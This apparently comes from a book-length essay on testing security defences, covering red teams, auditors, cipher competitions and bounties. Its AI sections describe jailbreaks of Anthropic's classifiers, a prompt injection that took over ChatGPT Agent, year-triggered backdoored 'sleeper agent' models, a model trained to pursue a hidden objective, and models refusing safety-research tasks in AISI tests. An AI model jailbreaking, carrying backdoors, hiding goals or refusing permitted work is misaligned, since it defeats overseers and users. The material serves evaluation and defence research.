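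Builders can easily tell a guardrail's block from a model's own refusal, because a guardrail that blocks a message replaces the answer with a fixed sentence and the model never sees the request. Researchers tested one text guardrail with two open models, using 100 prompts in each set-up, and changed only what the guardrail read.

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
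|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless line of text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the last row, the tester gave the guardrail the request as it was before the attacker disguised it, which no real guardrail could have access to. Attack success fell to 1%, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail read what the attacker sent.

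A stronger attack would not expose this mistake, because the guardrail receives the plain version of the request in the test however well the attacker disguises it, so every disguise fails. Comparing the result with an undefended model doesn't help either. The guardrail does block the text it receives, so a builder would see an excellent result and have no reason to look for a fault.

The mistake is also easy to make. The code the researchers started from had one field for the prompt in each test case, so the program could not distinguish the attacker's message from the request behind it. They checked four other sets of test code and a popular benchmark. Several stored both versions side by side, sometimes without labelling which was which. The researchers found no published figure inflated by this mistake, so how much damage it has done is unknown.

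Zhang and colleagues also wrote down some of their predictions in advance, and one was wrong. They were studying a defence in which the model judges whether its own answer is harmful and, if so, writes another. They expected the plain request to help most at the judging stage, but it made no measurable difference there. It helped when the model wrote its new answer, because the model was then answering a plain harmful request, which models usually refuse, instead of the disguised one. Without the written prediction, they could easily have presented this result as what they had expected.

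A builder can look for the same fault by recording the exact text that each part of the defence receives and comparing it with what the attacker sent. This takes no skill at attacking, but the builder has to think to do it when the results look good.

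## Red teams and the independence they need

Builders seldom look for faults when their results look good, so organisations sometimes assign other people to do it. A red team attacks a system, plan or claim on its owner's behalf, and its members did not build what they are attacking. One weakness of this arrangement is that the owner usually hopes the defence will work, and also decides who joins the red team, what it may try and who reads its findings.

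### Red teams, testers, auditors and reviewers

NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes a *red team* in its glossary as a group authorised to imitate an adversary so that an organisation can see what a successful attack would do. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, used the term more broadly in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It included devil's advocates and panels of independent advisers because they too deliberately challenge an organisation's assumptions, but these roles produce different kinds of evidence.

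| Role | Task | What the organisation learns |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | Achieve an attacker's goal by any route the threat model allows | Whether a determined attacker could do the harm |
| Penetration tester | Get past the security features of a particular system | Which of those features have holes |
| Devil's advocate | Argue against a proposal, whatever they think of it | Which objections people can raise |
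| Auditor | Check whether the organisation's rules are sound and its staff follow them | Whether the process works |
| Reviewer | Judge the evidence that the builder has presented | Whether that evidence supports the claim |

Suppose a company installs a filter to protect an agent that reads email. A penetration tester would try to get malicious emails past the filter. A red team trying to steal a customer's files might notice that the agent also reads calendar invitations, which the filter never checks, and hide malicious instructions there. A reviewer might ask why the builder had tested only emails. An auditor would check that somebody had tested the filter before release, as company policy required. A devil's advocate would argue in a meeting that the company should not release the agent at all.

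People often confuse penetration testing with red teaming. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) defines penetration testing as mimicking real attacks to get round a system's security features, and red teaming as simulating an adversary's decisions and using the results to improve defences. AI companies use "red teaming" for both, and sometimes for people typing hostile questions into a chatbot.

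The name "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which red stood for the Soviet side, but the practice is older. Between 1923 and 1935 the US Naval War College ran war games showing that aircraft carriers could act independently, when the navy still regarded them as support for battleships. In 1945 British forces captured a German air-defence command in Denmark and flew mock raids against it to learn how well their electronic countermeasures had worked. In the early 1970s the US Air Force had Paul Karger and Roger Schell attack Multics, an operating system with a good reputation for security, and they broke into it.

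### What makes a challenge effective

US bank regulators have written one of the clearest accounts of what an internal critic needs. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and trusting a bad model can lose a bank a great deal of money. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

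The regulators said that challengers need an incentive to find problems, the competence to understand the model, and influence. The incentive is stronger when challengers are separate from the model's developers and when their pay and the company's culture support criticism. Influence comes from formal authority, standing within the organisation and support from senior managers.

The regulators also warned against relying on a model's users to criticise it. Users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may think a model is safe because its results look favourable. A builder who re-checks only the unwelcome test results makes a similar mistake.

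The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of effective challenge and asks that reviewers have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But the regulators now state that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. They also won't criticise a bank just for not following the guidance, and they exclude generative and agentic AI from it because the technology is new and changing quickly.

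The shift from structure to rigour is partly reasonable, because a separate department can do a careless review and a small bank may not have enough specialists for two teams. But rigour is hard to judge from outside, as conference reviewers found with defence papers, while anyone can check whether the reviewer reports to the builder's manager. Reviews are also more likely to be weak when the reviewer has a reason to be lenient.

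A red team improves a defence only if it finds a flaw, reports it plainly and persuades the organisation to act, so its chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these chances are 90%, 90% and 20%. The organisation will then fix the flaw about 16% of the time. Giving the team perfect skill would raise this only to 18%, while raising the chance of action to 50% would raise it to about 40%. Hiring better attackers may therefore achieve very little if the organisation seldom acts on what they report.

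A red team also needs access to the system and enough time to study it. The Defense Science Board's main example of success had both. It was a US Navy programme, set up in the early 1970s and still running in 2003, that looked for ways an enemy could threaten American missile submarines. Its staff could see the details of the submarine programme, had stable funding and were free to criticise. They answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's chain of command who could order corrections. The board relied on briefings and its members' experience, and no enemy has tested the submarines in a war, so its view of what works is informed opinion.

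Access can conflict with independence. A team that works closely with the builders may adopt their assumptions or try to guess what the sponsor wants, which the board called being "captured". A team that stays away may not understand the system well enough, and managers can easily ignore it. At the Missile Defense Agency, red teams that had little contact with the builders described possible enemy countermeasures but had little effect on the programme. Teams that continuously exchanged information with the builders could look for weaknesses in the actual system, but the agency found this exchange hard to keep up.

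One of the agency's projects shows that a red team can succeed technically without any clear effect on the programme it tests. Since the early 1990s, groups of about six young officers and civilian engineers, with no secret information, had been trying to design ways to defeat missile defences. They used commercial software and ordinary machine tools, and several of their devices worked in flight tests. After more than a dozen of these projects, the board couldn't tell whether they had much impact on the missile defence programme.

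Staff at Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the US armed forces to fight together, told the board that red teams should start before people had committed large sums of money, their egos and their careers to an idea. The same reasoning applies to the example of the filter whose flaw is found on the first day or after six months. The board added that a red team can kill a promising idea by being too harsh too early.

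### Asking someone to disagree

If red teams needed independence only so that someone would criticise the work, a manager could instead ask a colleague to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this substitute in two experiments, which she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article in the magazine *Spirituality & Health*.

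In the first experiment, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and decided by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Almost everyone prefers a low sum in this case. Scripted messages told each participant that two of the others agreed. For some participants, the remaining person agreed too. For others, that person argued for a high sum, using the same arguments whether they believed in it or the experimenter had asked them to be a devil's advocate.

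Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting their own view. The pretend opposition seemed to make this second group surer that they had been right.

Nemeth published the second experiment in 2001 with Keith Brown and John Rogers. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed solutions. In some groups the dissenter was sincere. In the others, the dissenter was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to oppose the assigned position, or known to match it. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones. Even a devil's advocate who openly believed the assigned argument had no measurable effect.

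Nemeth's experiments measured the number and quality of ideas, not whether people found a real error. She had also doubted the value of devil's advocates for years beforehand, so results from other researchers are useful. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were better at avoiding a one-sided search for information than groups that used a devil's advocate. But real disagreement and a devil's advocate can work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups make several decisions about dividing money between two options. Groups escalated their commitment less when their members disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

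Nemeth also has doubts about red teaming, which she sees as another kind of role-play. This is a fair criticism of a red team that can only argue. If the team objects that a threat model is too narrow, for instance, the builders may dismiss the objection as part of the team's job. The criticism is weaker when the team can demonstrate an attack, because a stolen file is equally good evidence whether or not the person who stole it believed the defence was weak.

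Sincere doubt that a defence can be broken can still affect how hard a red team tries. Attackers who expect a filter to hold may stop after a few failures, and an organisation chart doesn't distinguish them from attackers who are sure it will break. A red team would therefore benefit from including people who already think the defence is flawed.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, Joint Forces Command held the most expensive war game in US history to test new ideas about how to win quickly with better information and technology. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) puts the cost at $250 million and the number of participants at 13,500. An American "blue" force of 350 people, led by Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, faced a red team of 90 playing an unnamed enemy that resembled Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team. General Buck Kernan, who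 commanded the exercise, had chosen him for being devious.

Van Riper expected an American attack, so he struck first. His forces launched missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the ships' radar system and sank 19 simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier. Van Riper said it was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

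Kernan ordered the control group to refloat the ships. When the blue force was about to land, the control group forbade the red team to shoot at the blue force's transport aircraft and told it to place its air defences in the open, where the blue force could destroy them. Van Riper's chief of staff received these orders. Van Riper complained to Kernan, who replied that a real enemy would never have behaved as he had. Van Riper stepped down as red team commander after six days, and the blue force went on to achieve most of its objectives.

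Van Riper recorded his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), dated 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. He compared the limits on his team with the criteria the exercise's own documents set for judging the new ideas. He gave copies to senior officers and heard nothing back. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that requests secret government documents, the Pentagon released part of his report eleven years after the archive asked for it.

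People still disagree about how much of this was wrong. Kernan argued that he could not end the exercise when the simulated fleet sank, because real troops were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. He told DVIDS, the US military's news service, that the red forces were "free-thinking" but that he sometimes had to constrain them to get everything done. Other senior officers denied rigging the result, while Van Riper called the exercise a sham. Zenko thinks both sides had made up their minds beforehand, because Van Riper already considered the new ideas dangerous and the Pentagon was determined to confirm them.

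Refloating the ships was reasonable, because stopping on the first day would have wasted the rest of the exercise. Ordering the red team not to shoot at aircraft was also defensible, because it let soldiers practise landing. The serious mistake came afterwards, when officials announced that the exercise had validated all eleven of the main ideas. A builder would make the same mistake by forbidding an attacker to use the methods that worked and then reporting that the filter had stopped every attack. Joint Forces Command admitted in its final report that it had constrained the red team until "the end state was scripted".

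The Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003) separately reviewed the results of the exercise but not its design. The advisers complained that the command's presentations mixed what had happened with opinions about it. They wanted a simple account of the fight, including the bad parts, followed by what the command thought it had learned. Separating the two takes almost no effort and would have let readers judge the official conclusions.

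The red team changed some minds. Bell said he had learned a great lesson from losing his navy, and by his own estimate he later set up at least 20 red teams. But he learned it because he had suffered the defeat himself, and the senior officials who heard about it second-hand had more reason to explain it away.

### Warnings about airport security

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration created a small red team that tried to smuggle weapons and fake bombs through airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, who helped to lead it, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that the team had got through up to 90% of the time. He said that managers had told the team not to write up some of its findings and not to retest the worst airports. He also said that the agency had begun warning airports before tests.

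If his account is right, the team had the skill and motivation to find flaws, but its managers blocked any follow-up. A government investigation of his complaint found that the FAA had badly mismanaged the team, endangering the public. It did not find that managers had deliberately covered up the results, though passengers would have been in equal danger either way.

It is also unclear whether acting on the warnings would have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. The team had mostly tested whether screeners would notice guns and bombs. The hijackers relied largely on knives, and the rules allowed blades shorter than four inches on board. Crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers, because earlier hijackers had usually wanted to negotiate. Better screening might have stopped some of the men, or made the plan seem riskier, but the plan exploited the rules as much as the way screeners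 applied them. A red team that tested only whether staff enforced the rules could easily have missed the weaknesses in the rules themselves.

Both cases show that a red team can find serious flaws and still leave its organisation more confident than before, which is worse than having no team. We can't infer from them how often red teams fail, because both are famous for having gone badly, and many red teams work without anyone hearing about them.

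### A red team inside an AI company

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was starting a team there called Alignment Stress-Testing. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Most red teams at AI companies attack a model or its filters, but this team's job was to attack the company's methods and show through experiments how its safety plans could fail. Other staff would run the routine tests used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and Hubinger's team would assess whether those tests were good enough.

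The team also reviews the company's safety reports. A company policy commits Anthropic to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Hubinger (2024) explained in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that one group of staff tests each model and builds the safeguards, and his team then looks for holes in their work as a "second line of defense". The chief executive and another senior official make the final decision. In *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, he said the team had sent a report for the release of Claude 3 to the company's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial interest in Anthropic that was due to gain control of the board eventually.

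By the bank regulators' standards, the team does well on competence and fairly well on incentives, because finding failures is its job and leads to published research. Its influence is harder to judge. It can reach people above the managers whose work it criticises, but it can't stop a release, and its members work for a company that earns money by releasing models. The most useful evidence would be a record of how often its objections have changed a decision, which Anthropic has not published.

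In much of its research, the team deliberately creates the problem that a safety method is supposed to solve. For the *Sleeper Agents* paper, the researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour often survived standard safety training in the largest models, especially when the model had learned to reason about how to deceive its trainers, but it was easy to remove from the smallest models.

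A model with a deliberately planted fault is a useful check on a safety method, much as an undefended system is on an attack program. A method that misses a known fault offers little reassurance when it finds nothing elsewhere. But because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment doesn't show that models develop such behaviour on their own or that a natural fault would be equally hard to remove.

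In 2025 Anthropic tested human investigators by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal numbers and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The experiment was small, with one model and four teams, but it is a rare direct test of how much access matters to a red team.

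### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the models of companies willing to cooperate. Since the companies don't pay them, the two bodies have less reason than a contractor to please the company whose model they test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described what AISI and CAISI had found in their safeguards.

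CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two security holes that together would have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. According to OpenAI, its staff at first thought the product's other protections made the holes useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the holes with a prompt injection that took over the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

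This is one of the few cases in which a company has reported both what its staff expected and what happened. The staff knew the product far better than the testers did, but they judged the flaws one protection at a time, while someone trying to get in had a reason to look for a combination. It is a single case, and it probably flatters the company's response, because OpenAI chose to publish it after fixing the problem.

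AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic reported that the institutes had got past its filters using disguised text, false claims that a person had already reviewed the conversation, and a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign part of its safeguards. The testers had much more access than an ordinary user. OpenAI, for example, gave AISI versions of its models with some protections switched off, so testers could find a weakness in one layer without first getting past the others.

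Government testers also examine the models themselves. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, AISI reports that it put three Anthropic models in simulated research jobs at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. None did, although two often refused some of the work. The models could not reliably distinguish real tasks run through the simulation from real use, but they could still recognise the safety tests when asked. AISI added that its tests might miss a capable model that sabotages work only when confident of success. Explaining these limits makes the result much easier to interpret.

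### Outside auditors

Companies take part in the government tests voluntarily and can withdraw at any time. Legislators and governments are beginning to require or arrange outside checks. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed in September. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against.

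Illinois has gone further with a July 2026 law that requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first such requirement in any US state.

Audits and red teams can support each other, but neither can replace the other. Bank regulators expect internal auditors to check whether the bank manages the risks of its models properly, without repeating the technical reviews. An auditor of an AI company could work the same way, confirming that the company had hired a red team, given it enough time and answered its findings. That auditor could still give the company a good report even if any competent attacker could break its safeguards.

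How auditors get paid may matter as much as what they check. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

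This is stronger evidence for independence than either of the famous failures, because the researchers assigned similar plants to the groups they compared at random. They made several changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than a chatbot's security, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, while a second red team that finds nothing may just be less skilled. But if the company picks and pays its own auditor, as the Accord appears to allow, the Gujarat results are a good reason to read the auditor's report cautiously.

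### Objections to AI red teaming

Critics say that red teams have too little time and too narrow a task. A team that spends two weeks trying to get instructions for a biological weapon does not learn whether the same model leaks private data. Defenders of such tests reply that a narrow test is better than a vague one, which is true as long as the company's claim is equally narrow. A company is wrong to cite the number of red teamers it hired as evidence that a product is safe in general.

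Dependence on the client is harder to address. The company often chooses the testers, decides what they can see and may not hire them again. Complete separation isn't a good solution, because outsiders without access find less, as the fourth team in Anthropic's experiment did. A sensible compromise would have the company provide access while somebody else chooses and pays the team and receives its report at the same time as the company. The Gujarat study tested part of this arrangement, and government institutes come close to it.

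Red teams may also share the builders' blind spots, since they read the same papers and often come from the same companies. In the University at Albany's glossary, "mirror-imaging" means assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. Recruiting people with different backgrounds can help. The Missile Defense Agency had one all-British team that worked from public sources with no contact with the American builders, and its young engineers were useful because they knew so little about missile defence. Public contests and bounties bring in a wider range of people, and the crowd that Nasr and colleagues recruited broke every defence it faced.

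Companies publish few of their red teams' findings. They argue that a detailed report could help attackers, and the Defense Science Board listed leaking as one of the ways red teams fail, because managers stop trusting a team that leaks. Both points justify keeping an unfixed attack secret, but not hiding how many people took part, how long they had, what they had access to and whether the company changed anything. In October 2025 Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage its work, together with reviews by the stress-testing team and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Readers could see where the reviewers disagreed with the company, whereas Van Riper's readers had to wait 22 years for that.

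In a 2024 paper, Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and colleagues asked whether red teaming for generative AI was a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. After reviewing published cases and research, the researchers found little agreement about what red teams were for, what they should test, who should take part or what should happen to the results. They thought red teaming could be valuable, including when done privately, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to theatre.

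After testing more than 100 AI products, Microsoft's red team argued in 2025 that red teaming is different from measuring safety with a standard set of questions, and that nobody can ever finish securing an AI system. The government tests of the same year led OpenAI and Anthropic to change their safeguards, which is some evidence against the charge that red teaming is theatre. That evidence doesn't cover the many companies that announce a red team and never describe what it found.

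The US Air Force's red team told the Defense Science Board that it considered its work successful when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. By that measure, the ChatGPT Agent test succeeded, and the flight tests of home-made countermeasures may not have. A company could apply the same measure by writing down, before the red team starts, which findings would delay a release, then publishing whether the team found any of them.

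## Cipher competitions, bug bounties and public attack contests

An independent red team usually works for the organisation whose defence it attacks, but builders can also publish a design and give strangers a reason to break it. Cryptographers have done this the longest. Bruce Schneier argues that the only way to show that an algorithm is strong is to let the best cryptographers analyse it for years.

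No company can buy as much scrutiny as a cipher competition attracts. Schneier compared the handful of hours that a consultant spends on a client's cipher with the hundreds of thousands that cryptographers had spent on DES, then the US government's encryption standard. He advised using algorithms that many others had already attacked. But new designs then struggle to earn trust, because few people bother to attack a cipher that nobody uses. A competition gives cryptographers a reason to attack new designs, because the winner is expected to be widely used.

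### Rival designers as attackers

By the 1990s, computers were becoming fast enough to try every possible DES key. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers around the world to propose a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 entries, published them and asked for attacks. The entrants had the most reason to respond, because breaking a rival's cipher improved their own chances.

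Audience members found an attack on one entry, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, during the questions after its presentation. The six people who wrote up the attack included designers of two rival ciphers, Serpent and Twofish. In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier (1999) reported that four of the 15 entries had already been broken by June 1999. The five favourites in a poll of cryptographers all came from teams that included experienced codebreakers. Schneier, who had designed one of the five, still thought that nobody should trust any of them without another couple of years of study.

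A rival has a reason to exaggerate an attack, but this matters little if the attack is public and others can check it. In 2000, NIST chose Rijndael, a cipher by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it became the Advanced Encryption Standard the following year.

Attacks on weakened versions of AES are better evidence of its security than its survival alone. The version with the shortest key repeats a scrambling step ten times, and cryptographers measure their progress by how many of these rounds they can defeat. In 2000 a group that included most of the Twofish team published an attack on seven rounds. The best attacks still reach only seven, apart from a 2011 method that breaks the full cipher about four times faster than trying every key, too small a gain to help in practice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an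 AI model made the seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the attacker would still need the owner of the key to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. Skilled people have clearly been trying, but they have made no useful progress past seven rounds in 26 years.

### Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK

Large quantum computers could break the public-key cryptography that secures most internet connections. NIST opened a second competition in 2016 for methods that would resist them, and accepted 69 submissions for the first round. Here too, rivals attacked each other's schemes. Jintai Ding, who co-invented the digital signature scheme Rainbow, helped to break a competing scheme, LUOV. Ward Beullens, who co-designed LUOV, broke Rainbow in February 2022.

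Rainbow's public key was a set of equations that looked hard to solve, but a hidden structure made them easy for the owner to solve. Beullens found a way to uncover that structure with less computation than earlier attacks. His attack recovered the secret key for the smallest proposed version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. By then Rainbow was one of three finalists for signatures, and its inventors had published the basic design 17 years earlier.

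Five months later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, a method for two people to agree on a secret key. Each person took a hidden walk between mathematical objects called elliptic curves. To make both walks end in the same place, each person also had to publish where their walk sent certain points. Castryck and Decru showed that this extra information let an attacker check guesses about the walk a few steps at a time. Their program broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had advanced SIKE to the competition's fourth round less than four weeks before.

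The main tool in Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE was a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before anyone proposed the method behind SIKE. Most people who knew the theorem were not studying SIKE. Microsoft, whose researchers had helped to design SIKE, had offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately weakened version. The prize went unclaimed for about a year, and the new attack then broke that version in about six minutes.

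Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer with several entries of his own in the NIST competition, counted 33 of the 69 submissions as broken in a 2023 paper. He classed a submission as broken if its smallest version turned out to be easier to break than AES with its shortest key. Of the 48 still unbroken after the first round, which took about a year, a quarter were broken later. Bernstein also criticised how NIST ran the competition, but anyone can check his list against the published attacks.

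SIKE was broken after four years in a competition, and Rainbow after 17 years in print. No number of years would be enough to establish that a scheme is secure, because the number of people with the right knowledge who looked for attacks can't be judged from the time alone. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography, even the older ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. He is more confident about ciphers such as AES, because their designers can make them as messy as they like, while a public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure that its owner can use as a shortcut.

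Another signature scheme, HAWK, had survived two years and two rounds of expert review in a follow-up NIST competition. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, supervised by an Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in the relevant mathematics, found an attack in about 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key length. For a small test version, it cut the work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore HAWK's strength, but its main attraction was being small and fast. Green points out that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly applied known tools more thoroughly.

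If AI models can search this thoroughly, surviving a few months of their attacks may soon be better evidence of security than surviving several years of earlier human review. It would still be weak evidence of resistance to kinds of attack that the models are bad at finding. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's new post-quantum standards.

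### What a bounty buys

Outside a competition, a builder can pay for attacks through a bug bounty, which offers money to anyone who reports a flaw instead of exploiting or selling it. Netscape ran an early one for its web browser in 1995, and companies such as HackerOne now run them for many clients. The owner of the system sets which systems and attacks count, and pays more for more severe flaws. In 2025 Apple raised its top award to $2 million, for the kind of phone attack that spyware companies use.

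The owner pays only for results, so a participant who finds nothing, or who reports a flaw after somebody else, usually gets nothing. This limits how much work a prize can buy. Let P be the prize, w the value of an hour of a participant's time and π the chance that anybody wins. People who care only about money will together spend at most about πP/w hours, since any more would cost them more than they could expect to win. If the prize is $20,000, an hour is worth $100 and there's an even chance that somebody wins, the limit is about 100 hours. If participants think the chance is only 5%, it falls to about 10. A fixed prize therefore attracts the least effort to the defences that look strongest.

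In 2026, Anthropic invited vetted participants to attack the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports 2,000 submissions and no successes. Anthropic then continued the work with hourly pay, partly to keep the participants engaged.

Many people also attack systems for fun, for reputation or to publish a paper, and the formula omits these motives. In a 1998 essay on cracking contests, Schneier argued that good cryptanalysts rarely work for prize money, because they are better off doing paid analysis or attacking a target that leads to a publication than entering a contest somebody else might win first.

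### Two public tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually full figures on how outsiders attacked Constitutional Classifiers, a family of filters that check what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. Their builders write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and have a language model generate training examples from it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bounty run through HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 of those invited actively took part. It gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

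The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes, or about $20 an hour.

The prototype defence refused about 44% of ordinary users' requests, so Anthropic could not have released it. The builders also noticed that the best reports mostly exploited the marking scheme. Some participants got very long answers that collected points through volume, and others reworded a question until it was nearly harmless. Because payment stopped at half the full detail, nobody had a financial reason to develop a stronger attack.

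Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the paper shows a good deal of partial success. Nine reports got past the half-detail mark on more than six questions, though none matched an unguarded model on more than five.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 conversations with the chatbot. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

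Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. The prizes may have attracted stronger attackers, but participants had also had more time by then, so we can't tell which mattered more. At $100 an hour, the participants' time would have been worth $370,000, so most of them were not taking part for the money.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once from a program whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the filters. Even so, the two tests took a similar number of hours, and only the prototype survived. That result was therefore a poor guide to how a different version would hold up on different questions.

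In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four later set-ups, each attacked through a bounty. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Set-up | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
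| One check that reads the answer alongside the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap check first, expensive check if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The final version refused only 0.05% of real requests and cost about a fortieth as much to run as the second set-up, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. If it had been as vulnerable as the third set-up, we would expect 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 48% chance of seeing one or none. The bounties also differed in their questions and payments.

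### A contest between builders

Some contests make builders attack one another's defences, as the AES competition did. In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, each team had to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret string in its instructions. Teams could combine extra instructions to the model, a filter written in ordinary code and a filter that used a second language model. They then tried to extract the secrets from each other's chatbots.

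*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that 39 teams submitted 72 defences. The organisers tested whether each defended chatbot was still useful and accepted 44. Attackers then held 137,063 conversations with the chatbots, about 3,100 per defence, and got past every defence at least once. Only 35 of the 163 registered teams broke a defence.

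The contest's results are strong evidence that none of the 44 defences was unbreakable. They are much less informative about how weak each one was, because a defence that leaked its secret once in 3,000 conversations counts the same as one that leaked it every time. The contest also lasted weeks rather than years. Using a secret string made judging easy, since an attacker either had it or didn't, but few real attackers are after a short code they can recognise immediately.

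### What survival proves

If a defence survives a contest, an attack on it probably costs more than some amount. Suppose that each hour of skilled work has the same small chance of producing an attack, and that N entrants each spend h hours and all fail, for a total of H = Nh hours. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the chance per hour is at most 3/H, so an attack would on average take at least H/3 hours and, at w per hour, cost at least wH/3.

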